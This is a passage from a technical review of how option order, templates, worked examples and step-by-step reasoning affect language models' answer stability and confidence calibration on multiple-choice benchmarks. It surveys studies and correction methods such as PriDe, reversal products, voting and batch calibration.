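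The limit alone could produce a correlation like this, so they divided each flip rate by its limit and shuffled the ratios among model-benchmark pairs with the same number of options. On four-option benchmarks with accuracy above 75%, the correlation was typically −0.95 in the shuffled data and was −0.94 in the real data, so the correlation in that range is no stronger than the limit alone would produce.

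Where accuracy was 75% or lower, a model could in principle flip on every question. The correlation there was still −0.88 in the real data but about zero in the shuffled data, so the limit can't explain it. Calculating both figures from the same answers doesn't explain it either. The overall correlation was −0.94 when Ok and colleagues took accuracy from different questions, and −0.89 when they took accuracy from different benchmarks.

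These correlations compare models that differ in size and training as well as accuracy, so they don't show that raising one model's accuracy with a different prompt will make its answers more stable. Accuracy is also much less closely related to which letters the flipping answers favour, as its correlation with the positional skew was only −0.33.

### Uncertainty as a common cause

A model with a clear preference for one option is less likely to change its answer when the options are reordered, and on easy questions that option is usually correct. Uncertainty could therefore make a model both less accurate and less stable. As described earlier, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

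This gap between the leading options predicts whether the model's answer will flip, as well as whether it is right. In random pairs of one flipping question and one that the model always got right, the flipping question had the smaller gap 88% of the time. When the other question always received the same wrong answer, the figure was 70%. When Ok and colleagues compared only questions that were similarly difficult for other models and on which the model's original answer was equally right or wrong, the flipping question still had the smaller gap in 75% of pairs.

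*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examines uncertainty by changing the number of options. Its models choose the most probable option letter without writing any reasoning. As the lists grew from 2 options to 20, the flip rate of the AnyJev method rose from 0.3% to 10.3% in one case and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. The test always compared two orders of the options, so longer lists did not have more chances to produce a flip. Predictions became less certain as the lists grew, and less certain predictions flipped more often. But longer lists also make a question harder, so this test doesn't fully separate uncertainty from accuracy.

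If reasoning widens the gap between the leading options, it should reduce flips whether or not it raises accuracy, because the wider gap may favor either the right option or a wrong one.

### When accuracy and stability move separately

If stability improved only because accuracy did, we would expect flips to fall roughly in proportion to wrong answers. As a rough check, the table uses Hanna and Feng's figures to show the relative change in each quantity when the models reasoned instead of answering directly. The last column shows the change in excess flips, calculated as in the earlier table by subtracting repeat disagreement from flips.

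| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers | Flip rate | Excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | −41% | −35% | −55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 0% | −6% | −53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | −4% | +8% | −58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −17% | −3% | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | −12% | −38% | −71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | +10% | +32% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | −15% | +5% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | −28% | +4% | −16% |

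The wrong-answer rates cover only readable replies in the original order, because the flip rates also leave out unreadable replies. Some of the large percentages on ARC-Challenge come from small numbers. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's wrong-answer rate there fell only from 4.2% to 3.7%.

Accuracy could explain the fall in GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU, since its wrong answers fell even more. It can't easily explain the results on ARC-Challenge, where the two closed models' flip rates moved in opposite directions even though their accuracy hardly changed. Nor does it explain why Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate stayed about the same when its accuracy rose.

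Excess flips fell by a larger percentage than wrong answers in seven of the eight cases. On MMLU, excess flips more than halved for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy barely changed. Reasoning therefore seems to weaken the effect of option order beyond what higher accuracy explains, although the estimates of excess flips are rough.

Other ways of answering can also improve stability without improving accuracy. When GPT-4.1 mini had to write a short answer before seeing the options, it flipped much less on MMLU, but its accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 81.8% for direct answers.

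There is less evidence of this kind for worked examples, and it is also mixed. In the ProSA study, examples made models less sensitive to the prompt on ARC-Challenge without a significant gain in accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' test on CommonsenseQA, examples made GPT-3.5 more accurate but nearly doubled its RStd.

### Stable wrong answers

A method can eliminate flips and still lower accuracy. In one of Hanna and Feng's tests, the models answered without seeing the options, and software then chose the option with the most similar text. The order of the options could not affect this choice, so the flip rate was zero. Accuracy on MMLU was 37% to 47%, compared with 59% to 84% for direct answers. The software found no suitable match for 14% to 20% of the questions, which explains part of the drop in accuracy.

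Ok and colleagues found a less extreme case when they combined each ordering of the options with its reversal. They multiplied each option's probabilities under the two orderings, then chose the option with the highest product. On benchmarks with at least three options, about 16% of questions stopped flipping and about 1% started. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, but the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by 6.2 points.

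In about two in five of the questions where the model's answer stopped flipping, the answer settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, that option had been the model's most frequent choice across the orderings. Combining the orderings removed the variation around the most frequent choice but couldn't correct that choice when it was wrong.

Reasoning could have a similar effect. When answering directly, a model that has learned a common misconception might change its answer as the options are reordered. With reasoning, it might argue for the same wrong option in every order. Its flip rate would then fall, and its accuracy could fall too. Reporting how many stable answers are right and how many wrong would reveal this.

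### Comparisons at equal accuracy

To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compare direct and reasoned answers on groups of questions where both are equally accurate. If the flip rates within each group were also equal, the gain in stability would be a by-product of accuracy. If reasoned answers still had fewer excess flips, reasoning would be reducing the influence of order in some way other than by raising accuracy.

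The two methods have to be compared on the same questions. *Maya a1* (2026), which describes a model built to choose between options, notes that the answers to some ambiguous questions will flip whichever model is used. It therefore compares models on the same 951 questions and uses a version of the model without option shuffling as a matched control.

The accuracy used to group the questions should come from separate data, such as separate runs or other models' results on the same questions. Grouping by accuracy over the tested rotations would partly group questions by whether they flip, because a question that a model gets right in two of four rotations has flipped by definition, and one it gets right in all four cannot have flipped.

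Equal overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a matched comparison either, because the two methods may get different questions right. Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU comes closest to a matched comparison in these results, since its accuracy among readable replies was the same with and without reasoning. But when unreadable replies are counted as wrong, reasoning corrected 98 wrong answers and made 72 correct ones wrong, so the model got a partly different set of questions right.

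## How do the two methods change calibration?

Both methods can raise a model's confidence more than they raise its accuracy. The first worked example often makes calibration worse, and adding more improves it inconsistently. When a model reasons before giving a letter, it assigns that letter a much higher probability, even when the answer is wrong. Models trained to reason usually state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, but they are still overconfident on hard questions. Hardly anyone has tested whether either method makes confidence less dependent on the answer format.

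### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The most common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

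Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always with a confidence of either 0.90 or 0.60.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

calibration error = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Its average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.71. This difference of 0.07 is smaller than the calibration error because the gaps in the two bins partly cancel out. In general, the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

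A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. If a model that is right 71% of the time gave every answer a confidence of 0.71, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Many studies also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence in several ways. One model had a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics problems, but its AUROC was 0.508.

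Calibration in this sense differs from Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, which corrects a model's preference for certain labels. A model without this preference can still assign a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right 70% of the time.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its chosen letter, asking it to state its confidence, or running the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. These measures can differ widely for the same answer.

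If 20 of 25 runs give B, the agreement is 80%. Agreement only works as a measure of confidence if the answers vary. In Hanna and Feng's repeat test, direct answers hardly varied, so their agreement would be close to 100% whether they were right or wrong. Agreement is more informative for reasoned answers.

Stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. Finlay and colleagues point out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, whereas afterwards it can judge a particular answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do both. On question sets unlike its training data, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points after it reasoned to a correct answer and fell by 3.6 points after a wrong one.

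### Calibration with worked examples

The first worked example often raises both accuracy and calibration error. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with LLaMA models on eight datasets, measuring confidence as the probability of the answer. The table shows LLaMA-30B's results on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Error, no examples | One | Four | Accuracy, no examples | One | Four |
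|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 35.6% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 64.8% |
| World Tree (science) | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 53.4% | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 45.0% | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 60.7% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| AG News (topics) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 37.0% | 83.0% | 82.1% |

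Going from no examples to one raised accuracy on all eight datasets but also raised calibration error on six. Adding more examples sometimes lowered the error again. With eight examples, it was back to 0.080 on SST-2 but still 0.289 on CommonsenseQA.

Without examples, the model can have a low calibration error because its confidence and accuracy are both low. On CommonsenseQA, the error of 0.048 means that its average confidence was within about 5 points of its 35.6% accuracy.

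A higher calibration error can also come from underconfidence. With one example, LLaMA-30B was right on 93% of the film reviews. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could have contributed at most 0.07 to the error of 0.163. The rest must have come from cases where the model chose the correct label but gave it too low a probability.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem on the question-answering sets. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers with high confidence grew with both the number of examples and model size. But the examples for these sets included written reasoning, so adding the first example probably introduced reasoning too. The results for CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, World Tree and StrategyQA therefore don't show the effect of each method separately.

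The variety of the examples seems to matter as well as their number. With eight different film reviews as examples, LLaMA-7B reached 95.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.064. Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of repeating a single example instead, which gave accuracies of 82.0% and 60.7% and calibration errors of 0.111 and 0.219, respectively.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), more examples generally raised accuracy but lowered calibration error only slightly on average. On one dataset about when to use a software tool, the error grew with more examples, although accuracy stayed stable. The table shows the calibration errors for two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. Dhar and colleagues chose the examples either at random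 or by similarity to the test question.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, random | CommonsenseQA, similar | MedQA, random | MedQA, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.218 | 0.183 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.207 | 0.193 | 0.288 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Similar examples gave a lower error in seven of the eight cases, but the choice of model affected the error much more. These errors aren't exactly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues because Dhar and colleagues used a smoothed version of the measure, which has no fixed bins.

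For Phi-4-mini with random examples, estimating the label preference caused by the examples and correcting for it raised the average error over eight datasets from 0.257 to 0.278.

Dhar and colleagues had more success using the examples to test the model. The model predicts each example's label from the examples before it. A small second model then compares these predictions with the correct labels, which are already in the prompt, and adjusts the confidence of the final answer. This reduced Phi-4-mini's average error from 0.257 to 0.072. The examples therefore contain information about the model's reliability that its own probabilities don't reflect well.

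### Letter probabilities after reasoning

Reasoning makes models assign a higher probability to the letter they choose, and the increase is larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. One prompt asked for only the letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. Both prompts included one worked example.

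All seven models gave their chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning. Higher accuracy explains part of the increase, because models are more confident when they are right, but it can't explain why confidence rose more on wrong answers. The table gives calibration errors for all questions and for only those where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
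|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, calibration error rose for five models and fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two OpenAI models. On questions whose answers didn't change, it rose for all seven. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both conditions by definition, so only the change in confidence can have raised the error. For the two OpenAI models, the gain in accuracy on other questions more than offset this increase.

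Confidence increased in nearly every subject. On questions about history or moral disputes, reasoning hardly improved accuracy and often lowered it, but the models became much more confident in their wrong answers.

### Why the letter becomes almost certain

Step-by-step reasoning changes what the probability of an answer letter measures. Before reasoning, it measures how likely the model thinks B is given only the question, whereas afterwards the model is also given an argument that may already contain the conclusion that B is correct. If the text just before the letter is "so the answer is carbon dioxide", and carbon dioxide is option B, almost any model will give B a probability close to 1.

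The chance that the model ends up answering B is an average over all the arguments it might write:

P(B given the question) = sum over arguments of P(argument given the question) × P(B given the question and the argument)

Suppose 60% of the arguments a model might write conclude that B is correct, and 40% conclude that C is. After each argument, the model gives the favoured letter a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The overall probability of B is then

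0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

A single reply that ends in B shows only the model's 0.99 confidence in B after writing out one argument. If the model is right on about 60% of such questions, its calibration error is about 0.39, although its average confidence across the arguments it could have written would have been well calibrated. Running the question several times would show that these arguments lead to different answers.

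Confidence may rise more for wrong answers partly because it starts lower. If a correct direct answer has a probability of 0.95, that probability can rise by at most 0.05, while a wrong one at 0.60 can rise by up to 0.40.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning is unsound. Fu and colleagues describe a model's reply to a question about which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model said that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. It then chose bradycardia, the correct answer, with a probability about 10 points higher than when it answered directly.

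The letter probability can still carry some information. In another of their cases, a model's reasoning coherently supported a wrong option, and the model gave that option's letter a probability of 94%. Letters that followed correct reasoning typically got over 99%. But such small differences near the top of the scale are hard to use without further adjustment.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

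Asking the model to state its confidence avoids part of this problem, because that confidence doesn't have to follow from the model's conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models. Both kinds reasoned about the question and about their confidence, then chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The table gives results for three pairs on two sets of factual questions without answer options.

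| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B, ordinary | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1-32B, reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, ordinary | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
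| EXAONE-Deep-32B, reasoning | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

The reasoning models had lower calibration errors even where they were less accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't explain their better calibration. Across six models and six sets of questions, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. A few of these comparisons are doubtful because the published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

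The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so the study compares two kinds of reasoning. Considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps improved calibration. When Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning so that it led straight to the answer, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the part where the model reflected on its confidence raised the error to 0.063. The ordinary models' calibration generally didn't improve as their reasoning went on.

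Worked examples can teach this kind of reasoning to ordinary models. With three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Its accuracy rose by less than three points on both. The other two models also improved, though less. Examples that show only answers don't show a model how to check an answer or express doubt.

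### Cues from the options

The list of options can affect how confident a model is. The ordinary model had a higher AUROC than the reasoning model in only three of the 36 comparisons, all on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues found that in these cases the ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence if the answer they had worked out was among the options. If it wasn't, they tended to choose the closest option and state 85%.

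An answer that matches no option must be wrong, so the drop in confidence to 85% separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the models were still far too confident, and they hadn't judged their own reasoning any better. They wouldn't have had the mismatch as a cue on a test without options.

How much it helps a model to check its answer against the options probably depends on which wrong options are listed. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem incorrectly and gets 48. If 48 isn't listed, the mismatch is evidence of an error. If 48 is listed because it results from a common mistake, the model finds a match and may state 95% confidence. The wrong options could then change the model's confidence even if its reasoning stayed the same. Calibration measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to open questions, or to another test with different wrong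 options.

### More reasoning, more overconfidence?

Two studies seem to contradict the finding that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini answered questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, accuracy and calibration improved with more effort, but the effect depended on the questions.

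On GPQA, where more reasoning can help a model work through the scientific problems, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them. There, high effort raised accuracy only a little and raised calibration error by much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, the calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since accuracy on them is always zero, the error equals the average confidence. This is a harsh test because any general rise in confidence counts as overconfidence, even though the same rise could be justified on questions that the model gets right.

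Adding a request for step-by-step analysis to the prompt made little difference for reasoning models. Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude.

The second study, *Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking. The model had to predict how confident climate scientists were in statements about the climate, on a scale from low to very high. Overconfidence here means predicting higher levels than the scientists had given, and it rose from 6% to 21.3% as the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. A model could overestimate the scientists' confidence while being unsure of its predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how confident the model is in its own answers.

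A newer comparison supports the idea that calibration depends on both the model and the difficulty of the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models. Overall, stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

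One task asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the prediction would fall within a certain number of years of the actual age. Life tables give the true probability. The average calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models, although their predictions were about equally good (54.2% against 52.8%). Both groups were told to reason step by step, so the difference came from the models, not the prompt. The two groups also differ in size and developer, which could account for some of it.

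Training for correct answers can also make stated confidence worse. Finlay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. On GPQA, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 38.6%, but its calibration error rose from 0.419 to 0.609. The larger model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, and its calibration error from 0.248 to 0.400. Both models already reasoned before this training, so reasoning alone didn't cause the increase in error. Adding a reward for accurate confidence, given both before and after reasoning, reduced the errors to 0.093 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger one.

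The studies therefore differ in what they count as confidence and in what they compare.

| Study | Kind of confidence | Comparison | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Letter probability | Direct answers and reasoned answers | Worse for five of seven models |
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated | Ordinary and reasoning models, both reasoning | Better in nearly all cases |
| Mei and colleagues | Stated | Low and high reasoning effort | Better where accuracy rises, worse on obscure facts |
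| Lacombe and colleagues | Predicted confidence of experts | No thinking and larger budgets | Predictions too high, but not a test of confidence in the model's own answers |
| Michael and colleagues | Stated | Chat and reasoning models, both asked to reason | Better on the life-expectancy task |
| Finlay and colleagues | Stated | Before and after training for correct answers | Worse on GPQA |

Most of these results are compatible. A reasoning model's stated confidence can be more accurate than an ordinary model's and still become too high when the model reasons for longer about a question it lacks the knowledge to answer. The answer letter after the reasoning can have a probability of 0.99 even if the model's stated confidence would be 70%. Michael and colleagues compared letter probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The letter probabilities tended to be higher,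 and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

### Does confidence depend on the format?

These studies cover only parts of this issue. None measures how a model's confidence on a question changes with the option order or template both with and without worked examples, or both with and without reasoning.

When a model answers directly, its letter probabilities should depend on the order of the options. In the earlier example with heat and light, the model chooses heat with a probability of 0.64 if heat is option A, and light with a probability of 0.56 if heat is option B. Both probabilities are low enough to suggest that the answer may be unstable. If the model reasons first and reaches the same two answers, both probabilities may be 0.99, which would no longer suggest instability.

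Low confidence flags many unstable answers when a model chooses without writing any text. In *Maya a1*, reordering the options flipped 53.9% of the base model's answers in the third of questions with the lowest confidence, compared with 15.8% in the middle third and 7.6% in the highest. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average letter probability of 0.68 but was right only 49% of the time. Its confidence from a single order did not show how much the results differed between orders, which averaging over several orders can reveal.

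Order can also affect stated confidence, and training can change the size of that effect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer would be correct from its activations just before the answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's calibration error for Qwen3-14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. A model can therefore overstate its confidence even when its activations contain a usable signal of its uncertainty.

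Xi and colleagues then trained models to state the probe's estimate as their confidence. On multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, this worked better than training them to state how often their sampled answers to a question were right, and the stated confidence depended half as much on the option order. This compares two ways of training, so it doesn't show whether reasoning itself changes how much confidence depends on order.

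*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scores how stable a model's stated confidence remains when the prompt's wording changes. The score was 0.986 when the request for an answer varied and 0.913 when the request for confidence varied. Changes to the confidence request included different number scales, words such as "certainty" instead of "probability", and a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Asking for stated confidence therefore adds another format detail, and in this test it mattered more than the wording of the request for an answer.

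## What can remove the format effects that remain?

Voting over a fixed set of option orderings completely removes the effect of reordering within that set, but the winning answer can still be wrong. Corrections that need less computation can reduce the bias that remains after worked examples or reasoning. Most of them make accuracy depend less on the correct option's position, but individual answers can still change when the options are reordered. No method tested so far removes sensitivity to templates.

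### Three corrections for option order

Zheng and colleagues designed a method called PriDe to remove a model's preference for certain letters. It starts from their formula, prior times belief, and assumes that neither factor depends on the order of the options. Taking logarithms gives

log(observed probability) = log(prior for the letter) + log(belief in the content) + constant

Over all K cyclic rotations, each content appears once beside each letter. The belief terms therefore add up to the same total for every letter, and only the prior can make one letter's average higher than another's:

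prior for a letter ∝ geometric mean of its probabilities over the K rotations

PriDe estimates this prior on a small sample, typically 5% of the questions. For every other question, it divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior and picks the letter with the highest result. It doesn't need the correct answers.

The reversal product, mentioned earlier, multiplies each option's probabilities under an ordering and its reversal. A majority vote picks the option content that the model chose most often across a fixed set of orderings, such as the K rotations.

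The radiator question shows how these methods differ. Suppose a model's beliefs in heat, light, solar and electrical are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and its prior favours A over each of the other letters by three to one. Each score below is the belief in an answer multiplied by the prior for its letter.

| Options in order, A to D | Scores, A to D | Uncorrected | PriDe | Reversal product | Vote |
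|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | 12, 3, 2, 1 | heat | heat | heat | heat |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | 3, 4, 3, 2 | heat | heat | heat | heat |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | 6, 1, 4, 3 | solar | heat | light | heat |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | 9, 2, 1, 4 | light | heat | heat | heat |

In the third row, PriDe divides the score for A by three, which leaves solar with 2 and heat with 4. The reversal product multiplies each option's original score by its score in the reversed order, where light has 9, heat 4, electrical 1 and solar 2. Light has the highest product, 27, because the reversal moved it to A. Heat has 16, solar 12 and electrical 1.

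PriDe works perfectly here because the example meets its assumptions exactly. In practice, it applies one average prior to all questions, although the preference may vary from question to question.

### Stable by construction

The vote has a flip rate of zero whatever answers the model gives, because all four rotations lead to the same four votes. This follows from the procedure, so it isn't evidence that the answers have improved.

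Suppose instead that the model favors light over heat by 4 to 3, but heat is correct. Without correction, it would answer heat in one of the four orderings. With PriDe or the vote, it would answer light every time, so its answers would be consistent but wrong. A vote can improve accuracy, as it did for most of Hanna and Feng's reasoned answers, but only a test with known correct answers can show whether it does.

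The guarantee also covers only the orders in the set. The 24 orders of four options form six groups of rotations, and a vote over one group can differ from a vote over another. When Ok and colleagues compared balanced sets of four orders, about one in ten answers that were stable in the cyclic set flipped in another set. Voting over all 24 orders removes this dependence on the choice of set, provided the model gives the same answer to identical prompts. If it doesn't, the vote can change from one run to the next.

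### Accuracy range and flips

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on their open models, using benchmarks with at least three options. They also tested a form of batch calibration, which estimates the prior from the average probability of each letter. The table gives the accuracy range (how much accuracy changes with the letter that holds the correct option) and the share of model pairs whose ranking depends on the ordering. The changes in flip rate are converted from the published average changes in its logarithm.

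| Method | Accuracy range | Change in flip rate | Rankings that reverse | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | | 15.4% | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 0% | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 points | −3% | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | −42% | 10.6% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | −42% | 10.6% | +2.9 points |

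PriDe narrowed the accuracy range almost as much as the reversal product did, but it left the flip rate nearly unchanged: 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. However, among questions that had flipped before the correction, PriDe reduced the share of answers on the model's favourite letter from 34.9% to 22.8%.

The reversal product cut flips by about 42% on this measure. Ok and colleagues also describe the reduction as about a third, probably because the two figures average the results differently. About two in five of the flips that the reversal product resolved ended on a wrong option.

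The product can't cancel every letter preference. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' scores on MMLU. On average, about half of the models' own preferences, measured by standard deviation, remained after the reversal.

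All of these results come from letter probabilities without reasoning. After reasoning, the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one letter, so correcting for a prior of three to one would not change the answer, even if the order of the options had influenced its reasoning. Voting can still help because it uses only the answers, not their probabilities.

### Corrections added to examples and reasoning

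*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined two corrections with worked examples and with step-by-step reasoning. The first, a pruning method, compares a model's activations on option orderings it gets wrong with those on orderings it gets right, and averages the difference over 32 questions. It then zeroes the rows of the model's output layer that respond most strongly to that difference, about 0.002% of the weights. The second adds "I don't know" to the options, then picks the most probable of the original ones.

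They measured letter imbalance by comparing p, the share of questions with the correct answer at a letter, with q, the share of the model's answers on that letter:

imbalance = sum over letters of p × log(p ÷ q)

A value of zero means the two distributions match. The table shows results on ARC-Challenge, without and with both corrections.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with | Imbalance, without | Imbalance, with |
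|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct | 52.3% | 65.3% | 0.494 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3-8B, three examples | 62.2% | 70.0% | 0.169 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 67.4% | 69.5% | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning | 66.6% | 66.9% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Mistral-7B, three examples | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0.054 | 0.032 |

For Llama-3-8B, reasoning alone did slightly better than the two corrections alone, and combining them did better still. On CommonsenseQA, however, Llama-3-8B scored 68.1% with the corrections but no reasoning, and 65.9% with both. When the corrections were combined with examples on that benchmark, imbalance rose from 0.026 to 0.037.

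Choi and colleagues also made all three examples from one training question, putting its options in a different order each time and always choosing the correct content. Unlike ordinary worked examples, these directly show that the order of the options shouldn't matter.

Much of Llama-3-8B's improvement may reflect a problem with how its answers were read. When software matched the model's written reply to the options instead of comparing letter probabilities, accuracy was 65.7% and imbalance was 0.007 without any correction. That is at least as good as the corrected result for direct answers. Mistral-7B did worse with this method, at 55.2%, so matching written replies isn't a general solution.

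The extra option is itself a format detail that can lower accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, Mistral-7B scored 46.4% without an extra option, but 9.7% when the extra option was "I know the answer" instead of "I don't know". Choi and colleagues measured imbalance from one ordering per question, so their results don't show whether fewer answers flipped when the order changed.

### Methods for templates

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared methods for reducing template sensitivity on 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and ten templates per task. The baseline prompt already included two worked examples, so the results show what other methods add to examples.

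Batch calibration did best. For each possible answer, it subtracts the average log probability over a batch of questions:

corrected score = log probability for this question − average log probability over the batch

This raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread between the best and worst templates for six. Averaging probabilities over several templates reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy because one bad template could distort the average. Fine-tuning on varied templates raised accuracy substantially but reduced the spread for only one model and increased it for another.

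Batch calibration pushes the answers towards an even split, which is a mistake if the correct answers aren't evenly split. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions in each task, the performance of batch calibration fell more than that of the other methods.

All eight models were also more sensitive to the template when they wrote their answers than when their answers were read from option probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was about 1.5 points with option probabilities and 16 points with written answers.

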